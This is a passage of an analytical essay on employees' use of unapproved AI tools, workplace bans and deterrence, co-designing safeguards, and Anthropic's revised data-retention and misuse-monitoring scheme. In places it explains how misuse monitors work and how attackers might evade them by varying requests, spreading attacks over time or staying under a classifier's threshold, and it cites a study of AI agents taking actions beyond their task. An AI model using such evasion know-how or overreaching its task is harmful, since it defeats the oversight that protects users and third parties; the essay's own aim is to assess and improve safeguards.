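| Employee doesn't know | 19% | 38% | About 16% |

Defying a ban was a small part of the problem in this study. Only about one in eleven of the people who admitted breaking rules worked under a ban. Almost half had no AI policy or didn't know of one, so they had presumably broken some other rule, such as one on confidentiality.

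Gillespie and colleagues take the 67% as a sign that bans may not work. But any use of generative AI breaks a ban, whereas employees elsewhere break a rule only if they do something more specific. Some companies, such as Samsung, also introduced a ban because staff had already leaked data.

The percentages also leave out anyone who stopped using AI because of the ban. For example, in a firm of 100 employees without a policy, 60 might use AI and 33% of them, about 20 people, might break a rule. If a ban at another firm of the same size cut the number of users to 30, and 67% of them broke a rule, that would also be about 20 people. There is some evidence that rules do stop people from using AI, since 14% of employees who never used it at work gave lack of approval as a reason.

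### Why later surveys disagree

Most surveys since then come from companies that sell software or security products, and many of these companies benefit if shadow AI looks alarming. Their estimates of the share of people who use unapproved tools range from about a quarter to well over half.

In the largest survey of 2026, Gartner, a research and advisory company, questioned 12,004 employees and managers in 40 countries. Deel, which sells software for managing staff, reports the results. PagerDuty, which sells software for running IT operations, asked the most direct question about defying a rule. Its April survey covered 1,250 office workers outside IT at companies with revenues of at least 500 million dollars (Janke, 2026, *Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization*).

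Other surveys cover different groups. Butler (2026) cites a Thomson Reuters figure for government staff, and Particle.news' *Shadow AI Becomes Second-Largest Shadow IT Risk at Work, New Report Finds* summarises a survey by the password manager company 1Password. HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* covers a survey by the computer maker Lenovo, and MarketingProfs covers one by the news site Cybernews.

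| Survey | People asked | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters | Government professionals | Tools the organisation hasn't approved | 27% |
| 1Password | 5,200 office and other "knowledge" workers | Unapproved tools | 27% |
| Lenovo | 6,000 employees of larger organisations | Use without IT oversight | Up to a third |
| Cybernews | 1,003 employed Americans | Tools the employer hasn't approved | 59% |
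| PagerDuty | 1,250 office workers at large companies | Use the worker believed was forbidden | 66% |
| Gartner | Employees with an AI tool from their employer | Use of a personal AI tool for work as well | 88% |

The surveys disagree in large part because they count different things. Gartner's 88% doesn't measure rule-breaking, because some employers allow personal tools, and it excludes people whose employer provides no AI tool. PagerDuty's figure depends on how many companies have AI rules, and 86% of its respondents thought theirs had a formal AI policy, about twice the share in the Melbourne study. Janke describes the 66% as a share of all office workers in one place and as a share of those who have used AI in another.

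Many respondents are partly guessing. Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, from Gallup, reports that in the second quarter of 2026 one in five American employees didn't know whether their organisation had introduced AI tools. Others may not realise that a tool is unapproved. Rowe's *Risks of 'Shadow AI'* describes a survey of 2,000 people for the security company BlackFog, in which 34% used the free version of a tool their company had approved. An employee could reasonably call that tool approved, but a security manager would object that the free version lacks the company's data protections.

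In PagerDuty's survey, 34% of respondents said they had put customer information into a public AI tool. That figure comes closer to measuring the harm than a count of people using unapproved tools, which wouldn't measure it even if the count were precise.

### Who gains and who bears the risk

Employees who use an unapproved tool benefit straight away. In a survey by the technology company TrustedTech, more than half the respondents said AI saved them at least three hours a week (Help Net Security, *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI*, 2026). Gillespie and colleagues found that almost half of employees feared being left behind if they didn't use AI. If customer data leaks, the customers and the company bear most of the loss, and nobody may ever trace the leak to the employee who pasted the data.

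Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 IBM study in which breaches cost an average of 670,000 dollars more at organisations with a lot of shadow AI. Those organisations may also have had weaker security in general, so shadow AI may not explain the whole difference.

Employers also gain from the faster work, which gives managers a reason to tolerate unapproved tools. BlackFog found that 21% of respondents expected their employer to overlook the use of such tools as long as the work was done on time. In the Cybernews survey, 57% of the users of unapproved tools said their direct manager knew and supported it. Three quarters of the users of unapproved tools had shared possibly sensitive information, the Journal of Accountancy reports.

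Many managers break the rule themselves. In *Bosses Using Banned AI Are the Biggest Threat to Workplace Data Security*, TrustedTech reports that 65% of decision-makers used unapproved AI tools, compared with 31% of the staff below them. Among top executives, the figure was 73%. TrustedTech says that use rises almost perfectly with seniority, but entry-level staff, at 36%, were above the average for everyone below decision-maker level.

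These decision-makers were also more worried about shadow AI than their staff were, so ignorance of the danger doesn't explain their behaviour. Help Net Security suggests that some may avoid approved tools because they don't want anyone to track what they do. They may also weigh the risk differently. In BlackFog's survey, 69% of top executives thought speed mattered more than privacy or security, compared with 37% of administrative staff.

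### Bans and blocking

Most people surveyed say they would obey a ban. Tech.co reports that 28% of employees who used AI at work told the accounting firm EisnerAmper they would keep using it if their employer prohibited it. In TrustedTech's survey, nearly a third said they would continue even if they might face disciplinary action. Both figures are predictions about a hypothetical ban. PagerDuty's 66%, which measures reported past behaviour, is more than twice as high, but it would include someone who broke a rule once, while the other two figures cover people who intend to continue.

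Some employees also lose more from a ban than others. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) is an interview study of blind and low-vision software professionals, some of whom secretly used AI at companies that had banned it entirely. One explained that without AI, finding a chat message during a meeting would mean pressing a series of buttons while everyone waited. Another participant, who sometimes supervised colleagues, had ignored forbidden AI use when it seemed responsible.

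Restrictions can also keep employers from learning which tasks an approved tool would need to handle. Another interviewee, whose company allowed only certain models, kept the description of a very useful application "quite generic" for fear that details would lead to new limits. In PagerDuty's survey, 39% said they would rather use AI without telling anyone than risk hearing that it wasn't allowed.

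Some companies enforce a ban by blocking AI services on their networks, but Canale and Soulis explain that this misses a lot of AI use. A network filter can detect an encrypted connection but not which program opened it. It can't detect AI use on laptops outside the company's network, models that run entirely on the laptop, or what an employee types into a personal phone.

Canale and Soulis built a detector that looks for AI agents on company laptops once an hour. When it finds one, it shows the employee a notice to acknowledge, but it doesn't block anything or read the content of anyone's work. In a small test on one computer, it found all 12 artificial agents in most runs and raised no alarms about similar programs that didn't use AI. About one scan in three detected an agent that ran only occasionally. If each scan had an independent one-in-three chance, eight hourly scans would find such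 an agent about 96% of the time. The test didn't measure whether people who saw the notice stopped using the agent.

A mathematical model of unapproved AI use, which Canale and Soulis also cite, predicts that prohibition leaves almost as much risk as the baseline policy. This prediction depends on the model's assumptions and is not an observation of real companies.

### Do punishments make employees comply?

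Researchers have studied penalties for breaking security rules much more thoroughly than penalties for using AI. *A Meta-Analysis of Deterrence Theory in Information Security Policy Compliance Research* (Trang and Brendel, 2019) combined 35 studies totaling 10,547 observations. The studies tested whether employees who expected more severe or more certain punishment complied more, or intended to.

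The average correlation with compliance was 0.29 for the severity of official punishment and 0.33 for its certainty, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Severity could account for about 8% of the differences in compliance between employees, and certainty for about 11% (the squares of the correlations).

Severity had less influence on well-meaning people. Its correlation was 0.24 for rule-breaking without malicious intent, such as failing to lock a computer, and 0.40 for behaviour that was at least partly malicious. The correlation for certainty didn't differ significantly between the two, at 0.36 and 0.30. An employer that wants to deter staff from pasting customer data into a chatbot might therefore do better to improve its chances of noticing than to make the penalty harsher.

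These correlations come mostly from questionnaires, and many of the studies asked about imaginary situations. Employees who already follow the rules may believe more firmly that the company punishes those who don't. Trang and Brendel conclude that deterrence works to some extent, but that its effect on everyday work in Western settings appears small.

Two other meta-analyses suggest that personal and social motives are more important. *Seeing the forest and the trees* found that employees' attitudes, beliefs and sense of what others expect were important to compliance, while rewards and punishments were relatively weakly linked to it. *Validating a Control-Based Model of Information Security Policy Compliance* found that informal social pressure and self-control promoted compliance more than formal controls did. But Trang and Brendel found that fear of losing the respect of managers or colleagues,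 which only four of the studies they reviewed measured, was no more effective than fear of official punishment.

If social expectations are as important as this research suggests, executives who use forbidden tools undermine the rule for everyone. In PagerDuty's survey, 81% of respondents believed their company applied its AI rules differently to leaders. Nearly half of those who had used AI outside the rules had faced a formal consequence such as a warning, but the survey can't show how many other people these punishments deterred.

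Compliance is also an imperfect measure of security. Cram and D'Arcy (2023), in *Barking Up the Wrong Tree?*, point out that the link between compliance and organisational outcomes is unclear, that policies vary widely in clarity, and that employees don't always know them. A company could persuade everyone to stop asking chatbots about spreadsheet formulas without protecting any customers. It would gain more from a narrower rule about customer data that employees follow.

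### What training can do

Training makes most sense for the many employees who don't know the rules. In TrustedTech's survey, about 44% of respondents thought their organisation provided too little training on using AI safely, but most said they already understood the risks of unapproved tools. Senior employees were more likely than others both to have had formal training and to use unapproved tools, so training alone evidently doesn't stop people who have a strong reason to break the rules.

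Training could increase the use of AI. In Gillespie and colleagues' statistical models, knowledge of AI and skill in using it best predicted both how often employees used AI and how critically they used it, such as whether they checked its answers. This finding is useful if the employer's main concern is mistakes, but it doesn't show that trained employees are more careful with confidential data.

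### An approved tool good enough to use

Employees often say they use unapproved tools because the approved ones don't meet their needs or don't exist. In Cybernews' survey, 52% had approved AI tools at work, but only 33% said those tools fully met their needs. An MIT report described by Fortune (2025) found that employees could easily adapt consumer tools to their work, while official systems were often inflexible and didn't remember earlier conversations.

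An approved tool can still fail at the task. *Making AI Work* (Lee, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a project at an Australian university to let non-technical staff ask Microsoft Copilot about spending on staff development. The records for a single faculty would exceed 35,000 rows a year, more than the model could process at once. One employee privately wrote a program to summarise the data first, which made Copilot usable but created a system outside the university's controls. This is one person's account, but it shows that employers need to test approved tools on the work people will do with them.

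Some evidence suggests that better tools reduce shadow AI. According to Deel, the security company Netskope found that the share of AI users with accounts managed by their employer rose to 62% over a year in which more companies introduced their own tools. This is the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison, but other things changed during the year, and employees can have both a managed account and a personal one. Gartner's 88% suggests that most use both. IBM's *Is rising AI adoption across the US workforce creating shadow AI risks?* reports that only 22% of American office workers rely entirely on AI tools from their employer.

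An approved tool could protect more confidential data than a ban, even though the surveys, taken at face value, suggest that more employees would keep using personal tools. In a company where 600 people use AI, 168 would still use personal tools if 28% carried on after a ban. If the company instead provided an approved tool and 88% also used a personal one, the number would be 528. The 28% is only what people say they would do, and the 88% includes people who use personal tools only for harmless tasks. The approved tool would protect more data if each of the 528 sent less than about a third as much confidential material to personal tools as each of the 168 did. That is plausible if people use the approved tool for sensitive work, but none of these surveys measures it.

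No public experiment appears to have settled why employees use forbidden AI tools. A large employer could run one by giving an approved tool to randomly chosen departments a few months before the others and comparing how much confidential data each group sent to personal accounts. It would also need to check for use on personal devices, perhaps through an anonymous survey, because employees who hid their use could otherwise be counted as complying.

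Employers don't always have to build or buy a replacement. Canale and Soulis cite a study of 27 unofficial systems that companies had discovered. The companies phased out some, replaced others, and let the rest continue, managed by either the IT department or the team that used them. An employer can likewise keep and manage an AI tool its staff already like, if the staff are willing to admit they use it.

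## What changes when users help design a safeguard?

An employer can adopt an AI tool that its staff have already chosen and like, or it can involve them earlier through co-design, in which the people who will use a safeguard help decide how it works. Supporters of co-design expect the safeguard to obstruct less legitimate work and users to accept it more willingly because they helped make it. There is some evidence that co-design produces better safeguards, but hardly any that taking part makes people comply with them.

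### What users can decide

Companies use words like "co-design" and "feedback" loosely. The simplest way to tell the arrangements apart is to ask what the users can decide.

| Arrangement | What users do | What they can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint channel | Report a problem after it happens | Nothing |
| User testing | Try out a design while its makers watch | Nothing directly, though the makers may fix what goes wrong |
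| Consultation | Comment on a draft | Nothing, because the provider can ignore the comments |
| Co-design | Work out rules together with safety staff | At least some of the rules |
| User control | Set their own rules | Whatever the settings allow |

Experts commented on the rules for Anthropic's biology classifier, but Anthropic kept the final say, so by this test it was consultation rather than co-design. Consultation can still be more useful than co-design if the provider acts on the comments and the co-designers could decide only trivial matters.

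*Co-Producing AI* (2025) found that most efforts to involve people in AI development are limited. Developers often ask for opinions during one phase, while experts keep control of defining the problem, releasing the system and governing it afterwards. *The Right to AI* (2025) examines whether nine participatory projects influenced the design of AI or were largely symbolic. One of them is Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, in which members of the public helped write principles for training a model.

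### From watching the work to revising the limit

If a hospital's AI assistant refuses many of its nurses' questions about drug doses, the hospital could start by having the people who will set the assistant's limits do the nurses' work for an hour. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes four workshops that used this approach for checking an AI system's grading of students' answers. Participants had 20 minutes to check two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. They listed the support they needed only after doing this, and in a second session they made paper sketches of the screen they wanted. People who have just worked at that pace are less likely to design a screen that takes a minute to read.

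Next, the hospital would log each refusal and what the nurse did afterwards. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* similarly examined when doctors overrode or deferred a warning about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, and what comments they left. Comments help explain overrides that would otherwise look careless.

Nurses and safety staff would then set the limits together. The nurses know which questions they need to ask, and the safety staff know which answers could help someone poison a patient, so neither group can set a sensible limit alone. Both may also change their minds as they learn more. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) allows for such changes in six workshops on how much a medical AI system should reveal about its workings. Participants state the minimum they would accept in five situations, hear a briefing of up to 20 minutes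 on what the available explanation methods can and can't do, and answer again. The organisers use the second set of answers to choose priorities for the last workshop. Lawyers also answer questions about liability, so that participants don't agree on something the hospital can't lawfully do.

The hospital would have to test whether the new limit blocks harmless questions, lets harmful ones be answered, or leads people to work around it, for example by asking a chatbot on a personal phone. Testing only for blocked harmless questions would favour the loosest limit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how Penda Health, a chain of Kenyan clinics, tested an AI system that warns clinicians about possible mistakes. Red alerts, the most serious kind, appeared too often for gaps in a patient's history, and Penda's staff knew that clinicians might start to ignore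 them. The staff also wanted missing vital signs to trigger a red alert, so they put examples in the model's instructions. Clinicians had often explained the next steps to the patient before some of the advice arrived, which made it awkward to follow. Penda's clinical quality and IT teams did this testing before release, so it involved colleagues of the eventual users more than the users themselves.

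Finally, the hospital would revise the limit and compare versions. *Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support* (Austrian, Mendoza and colleagues, 2021) describes quick randomised trials that show different staff different versions of a warning in a hospital's records system. Such a trial can settle a disagreement that the most confident speaker in the workshop would otherwise win.

### Why regulated companies refused Fable 5's data rule

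The best-documented recent case of customers changing an AI safeguard began in June 2026, when Anthropic started requiring 30 days of data storage from organisations that wanted to use Fable 5. Anthropic wanted the data to detect misuse spread over many requests. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a request in the hope that one gets through. Anthropic's staff could read stored conversations only in limited circumstances, such as when an automated system had flagged one, and a log that reviewers couldn't alter recorded each access.

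Customers generally accepted the reasons for monitoring but couldn't accept Anthropic holding and reading the data. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that a company would have had to notify its own customers about Anthropic, rework contracts and satisfy internal rules on storing sensitive material. Many companies must also follow rules on who may see privileged legal documents, unpublished financial information or reports on drug safety, and they had trained and cleared their own staff for this but not Anthropic's.

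Many businesses therefore declined to use Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs an AI benchmark, declined to run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed its private questions. In August, Anthropic wrote in a risk report quoted by Axios that the rule would probably be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow. Anthropic still called the rule "essential" for detecting sophisticated attacks.

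### What the customers changed

On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had developed with more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* cites an Anthropic executive as saying the company spent hundreds of hours working with customers. Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks, helped define who would hold the data and the keys, what automated review could access, and when a person could look at the data.

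The new system changed some parts of the June rule and left others alone:

| | June rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where the logs are | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | In the customer's own cloud account, if it chooses |
| Who controls the encryption keys | Anthropic by default | The customer, if it chooses |
| What looks for misuse | Anthropic's automated systems | Anthropic's automated systems |
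| Who reads a flagged conversation | Approved Anthropic staff | The customer's staff |
| How long the logs last | 30 days | 30 days |

The customers helped decide how companies' data would be handled, but the published accounts don't suggest that they helped decide what counts as misuse or how the software detects it. They also joined late. By early April, Anthropic had finished an internal report on how new retention rules could improve its safeguards, and it describes working with customers only after they found the resulting rule difficult. This fits the pattern in *Co-Producing AI*, in which experts define the problem before anyone else takes part. The 30-day period also stayed the same, although Help Net Security points out that Anthropic had never argued that detection required exactly that long.

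It is hard to tell whether the customers achieved more by taking part or by threatening to leave. OpenAI had reaffirmed in August that it would serve its best models to approved businesses without storing their data. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses and was about to sell shares to the public, so it might have changed the rule without holding any workshops. But commercial pressure alone would have been a reason to drop storage altogether, and the consultations helped Anthropic find a version that kept some monitoring.

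### What Anthropic's staff can no longer check

Under the new system, the customer's own staff have to read the flags and act on them. This may work better than the old system if an outsider has stolen an employee's login, because the customer is the victim and its security team can quickly find out whether the employee sent the requests. Staff who know the business can also clear up false alarms faster than a stranger could.

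The arrangement is weaker when the customer's interests conflict with other people's. A laboratory might prefer not to investigate a senior scientist whose requests look like work on a dangerous pathogen, and a small security team may not have time for another queue of alerts. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic also receives an alert but can't see the conversations behind it. So it would have trouble checking a customer's assurance that nothing was wrong. An attacker who used stolen logins from three companies would leave part of the evidence in each company's storage, and Anthropic hasn't explained whether its alerts contain enough information to connect those parts.

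The loss has to be weighed against the benefit of covering companies that had stayed away. Suppose that 100 serious cases of misuse arise among these customers and that the software flags 90% of the cases it monitors. If Anthropic's reviewers acted on 95% of the flags, the June rule would stop about 86 cases if every company accepted it, but only 43 if companies with half of the cases refused and used tools without such monitoring. If every company accepted the new system, it would stop more cases than the half-accepted June rule as long as customers acted on more than about 48% of flags. It would stop more than a fully accepted June rule only if they acted on more than 95%. Anthropic has published no figures for any of these shares.

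### What Anthropic has delivered

At first, Anthropic gave customers less monitoring instead of a different kind. Until the new system was ready, it suspended data storage for eligible companies using Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, though it had called that storage essential only weeks before.

Anthropic began rolling out an early version on 23 November. Metz reports that Anthropic's software, which the cloud service runs, occasionally scans the stored data for 15 minutes and sends the customer details of anything suspicious. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage.

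The new system also makes Claude less useful. Anthropic's *API and data retention* says that customers whose data Anthropic doesn't store can't submit new batches of requests for later processing or use the service that runs agents on Anthropic's computers. Customers who hold their own encryption key can't make the strongest models answer in a fixed data format. Anthropic also reserves the right to keep flagged conversations for up to two years, whatever the customer's arrangement. The document doesn't explain how this fits with Anthropic's assurance that it can't see the data behind an alert.

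Many customers can't get the system. Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* asks organisations to apply and says that applying doesn't guarantee access. PYMNTS reported in September that the June rule would continue to apply to subscribers without an enterprise plan. A two-person law firm may have the same duty of confidentiality as a large one but is much less likely to have a security chief whom Anthropic consults.

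### A trial in 28 clinics

None of this shows that customers who helped design a safeguard work around it less. The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from medicine and predates today's AI models. *Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices* (Trinkley, Kroehl and colleagues, 2021) compared two computer alerts that reminded doctors to prescribe beta-blockers to patients with a type of heart failure. One was the medical records company's standard alert. The researchers designed the other with extensive advice from clinicians and patients, and revised it after clinicians tried it. They randomly assigned 28 primary care clinics to one alert or the other.

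| | Designed with users | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts shown | 106 | 59 |
| Alerts that clinicians engaged with | 62% | 29% |
| Alerts that led to a prescription | 14% | 0% |

The researchers ended the trial early because the standard alert hadn't changed any prescriptions. Most of the 21 clinicians they interviewed preferred the alert designed with users.

The trial can't show that user participation caused the difference, because the alerts differed in many ways and a skilled designer might have made all the changes without consulting users. The alert designed with users displayed the patient's recent blood pressure and heart rate, explained the drug's benefit, and let the doctor prepare an order without opening another screen. It also had no "dismiss" button, and the easiest way to close it was to accept, which prepared a prescription. Two clinicians ordered the drug by accident,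 but the researchers excluded these orders from the results and neither patient collected the medicine.

The lack of a dismiss button also makes engagement a doubtful measure, since the researchers counted doctors as engaged if they did anything other than dismiss the alert outright. The prescriptions are better evidence, but the statistical test treated every alert as independent even though the same clinics and doctors saw several, so the result is less certain than it looks. The alert also reminded doctors to help a patient, and they might feel differently about a safeguard that blocked a treatment.

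### Young people, workers and doctors

More recent projects concern AI itself but rarely measure whether people use or bypass the result. In *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (2026), participants listed what chatbots did badly when people asked for emotional support, then made storyboards and simple prototypes of the behaviour they wanted. The researchers refined the list with clinical experts, AI safety researchers and other young adults. They had asked participants to avoid illegal or harmful topics, a sensible precaution that also excluded some of the conversations in which limits matter most.

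In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), schoolchildren had more power, but only over chatbots they built themselves. They tested the chatbots for factual errors and revised them after classmates tried them. The older pupils spent five 90-minute sessions on this, which gave them time to discover that a first set of instructions often doesn't work as intended.

Adults often speak for young people when safeguards are designed. For *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), researchers asked parents and experts to mark worrying parts of conversations with AI companions and to propose and rank ways of intervening. The researchers also asked how to balance teenagers' freedom to explore against the need to protect them. Adults can say which limits they prefer, but not whether teenagers would accept them. Experts can also correct developers who misjudge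 children. *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026), a study of how child-safety experts judge chatbots, criticises existing safety tests for simulating children unrealistically and, in some cases, for treating too many questions as problematic.

Workers have sometimes been able to reject a design outright. *Participatory AI* (2025), a review of Scandinavian projects, describes a system that helps factory workers tell apart nearly symmetrical objects. The workers turned down augmented-reality glasses and chose a display on the table. In another project, participants rejected automation, which saved the developers from building features nobody wanted. These users had more power to decide than most AI projects offer. But nobody followed the factory workers over time to see whether they kept using the display.

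For *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), researchers interviewed clinicians about how they use patients' records, then worked with them to design a "cockpit", a screen for reviewing a diagnostic AI system's diagnosis and treatment plan. The sessions focused on what a doctor needs to see to judge a plan. Many coding agents' permission prompts don't show users what they need to judge the agent's proposed action.

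### Does taking part make people comply?

People seem to like AI systems more when they have some control over them. In *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), 116 people played a game with an AI partner and rated it as more predictable, effective and enjoyable when they could adjust its behaviour. This is only weak evidence that control would make people obey a limit that gets in the way of their work.

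Users who feel in control can also fail to notice that they are less protected. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, which simulated a day of agent actions, people who wrote their own rules felt no more in control than the others and stopped fewer of the actions that exceeded the agent's task. Each of the 35 rule-writers set one rule for spending, one for sending or publishing, one for deleting and one for reading private information. Most of the rules were simply "ask me", and 90% of the overreaching actions that went ahead in this group did so because the participant approved them when asked.

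The rules on private information were the clearest missed opportunity. None of the agent's required tasks needed private data, so a rule of "never" would have stopped every overreaching action of this kind without blocking useful work. Ten people chose "never", 23 chose "ask me" and two chose "allow". Choosing "ask me" was understandable, because people couldn't know in advance what would come up that day. Writing the rules cut prompts from 18 to about 11, but it didn't reliably reduce the total time people spent, including the time to set the rules.

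These participants controlled the rules but had no safety staff to help them. Someone who knew what agents tend to do could have shown them typical actions that each rule would cover, and the study recommends building such examples into the software. Its results are therefore a reason not to leave the decision to users alone, but they provide little evidence about what users would decide with help.

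Nobody seems to have compared the same kind of AI safeguard designed with and without its users and then counted workarounds. Comparing only two versions would leave the same doubt as the clinic trial about whether people were responding to better rules or to their colleagues' involvement. A company could divide its programming teams into three groups. The first would get an agent's standard permission rules, the second would get rules that some of their colleagues had set with the security staff, and the third would get the same rules as the second without learning who had set them. If the second and third groups bypassed the rules equally often but less than the first, people would be responding to better rules. If the second group bypassed them least, knowing that colleagues had taken part would also matter.

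Even a positive result would apply mainly to people who know and trust the participants. Anthropic worked with companies' security, product, compliance and delivery teams. A bank employee whose prompts the software scans has probably never heard of those discussions, and has the same reasons as before to use a personal chatbot.

### People outside the room

Participants in these projects are rarely typical users. Help Net Security describes Anthropic's customers as a self-selected group of large buyers, and some of those who praise the system in Anthropic's announcement are the company's service partners. Workshop volunteers have spare time and an interest in the subject. A safeguard that suits them may be a nuisance to people who couldn't attend, such as night-shift nurses.

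The people whom misuse would harm are even less likely to take part, and users can give up protection that others depend on. Nobody in the discussions with the banks represented the possible victims of a biological weapon, who might have wanted Anthropic's staff to keep reading the flags. But other outsiders, such as a law firm's clients, gain when fewer strangers can read their documents, and the firm argued for that on their behalf.

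Professionals who work with victims can partly fill the gap. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026) reports on five workshops, one of them on child safety, with people from 15 countries who protect users online. Participants discussed how attackers might use generative AI and how they themselves might use it. The researchers published few details about the participants to make them harder to identify. A company could invite people with this experience to review any concession that users request and raise objections before it takes effect.

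Attackers can learn from an open process too. If a workshop published the exact score at which a classifier blocks a request, or how often software scans a company's logs, an attacker could stay just below the score or spread an attack out over time. Users don't need these details to decide which ordinary tasks must work. Anthropic has kept one such detail private, which is how long a period its software searches for patterns. But secrecy also means customers must take the quality of the detection on trust. An independent auditor could examine it without publishing the details, though according to the DeepLearning.AI article, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had released such an audit when they previewed their systems.

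## When should a safeguard stay on against the user's wishes?

Users who help design a safeguard can make it less annoying, but may still not want it, especially if it mainly protects other people. There are two main views on what a provider or government should do in that case.

On one view, designers should soften a safeguard until users will accept it, because it gives no protection once users switch it off. An unpopular safeguard may also just move the risk elsewhere, since the provider can't monitor users who leave for a tool without safeguards.

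The other view is that someone has to impose the safeguard when the harm would fall on others, because users who bear none of the loss have little reason to accept any inconvenience. Their opinion is a poor guide to how strict a biology classifier should be. Some safeguards, such as the hard denials in coding agents, already work this way.

The two views mostly agree about a programmer who wants an agent to work unchecked on a spare copy of the programmer's own files, since nobody else would suffer. They disagree about safeguards that protect strangers, and much of that disagreement is about facts: how many people would get round a compulsory safeguard, how much harm they would do, and how useful their other tools are.

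### Friction that works because people feel it

Some safeguards protect people only by interrupting them. Cognitive forcing functions, such as checklists and delays, make people stop and think before they accept a suggestion. Doctors used them to avoid hasty diagnoses before researchers applied them to advice from AI.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested them on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower. A simulated AI offered advice with reasons, and was wrong a quarter of the time. Some participants saw the advice at once. Others had to click to see it, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds. When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to remove, the results were:

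| | Chose the right ingredient | Followed the wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | Not applicable |
| Advice shown at once | 8% | 64% |
| Forcing designs | 27% | 48% |

The forcing designs helped people resist bad advice, though people with no AI still did much better on the questions where the AI was wrong. Across all the questions, including those where the AI was right, forcing made no significant difference (57% chose the right ingredient, compared with 56%). Participants who had to think harder may have rejected some good advice too. Forcing designs are therefore easiest to justify where following bad advice does much more damage than ignoring good advice, as with a drug dose.

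Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports that participants disliked forcing designs, but the evidence is mixed. Buçinca and colleagues found that people handled the AI's mistakes best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. But people who catch an AI's mistakes have good reason to like it less, whatever the design. On average, participants rated their wish to use the system at 3.6 out of 5 with forcing and 3.8 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The dislike was clear only among people who enjoy demanding mental work, who also gained the most from forcing.

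Later trials with language models have not clearly shown the same benefit. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group first answered questions about what each step of the plan assumed, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

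People who examined the assumptions accepted flawed drafts significantly less often than those who considered what-if questions, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. Ghosh and colleagues also report that, after adjusting for differences between participants, the assumptions group was less accurate than the control group, the reverse of the unadjusted comparison. The trial therefore gives little reason to impose either exercise. It also gives a reason not to choose between them by popularity, because users thought the what-if questions more helpful even though that group accepted flawed drafts more often.

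Doctors also accept bad advice from language models, even after training. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI and could consult ChatGPT about six fictitious patients. Those whose version gave deliberately flawed suggestions scored significantly lower than the others.

A warning that users are free to ignore may help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 trained physicians and six cases, three of which came with seriously wrong advice from ChatGPT. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning. They may have done better because the traffic light gave them some indication of which advice to doubt,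 rather than because they thought harder.

### How much friction people will stand

In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) gave 24 people six deliberately awkward chatbots to help them write short paragraphs. One replied only with questions, one gave a single sentence at a time, and another hid its answer after 15 seconds. All six made people feel more strongly that the writing was their own, and most helped them remember what they had written.

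All six also increased the workload and took longer, on average, than writing the paragraph without AI. If a provider imposed friction like this, people who wanted to save time would have no reason to use the product. One chatbot required at least 20 words from the user and replied with about half as many words as it received. A participant called this "not a good trade-off". Another participant padded requests with strings of repeated letters, and a third pasted in the chatbot's earlier text. Both met the word count without doing the thinking it was supposed to encourage.

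Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist at the Catholic University of Milan, told Communications of the ACM that professionals in fields such as medicine and law may accept friction, whereas consumers usually abandon systems that demand mental effort. This is his opinion, but it fits the fact that consumers can quit more easily. A student can stop using a chatbot that annoys them, while a hospital can require its doctors to record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. Patients have good reason to want that requirement, because they would suffer from a careless decision.

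As a compromise, Buçinca and colleagues suggest forcing people to think only in the small share of cases where this is likely to improve the decision. The system would need to predict those cases, for instance from the AI's uncertainty about its own advice.

### What age checks have achieved

Britain's age checks are a much larger test of a compulsory safeguard that people can avoid. Since July 2025, the Online Safety Act has required all pornography sites to check that visitors are adults. Most sites do this by estimating age from a face or matching a face to a photo ID. The *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) by Ofcom, the communications regulator, counts more than 69 million completed checks on 32 services in the second half of 2025, 23 times as many as in the first half.

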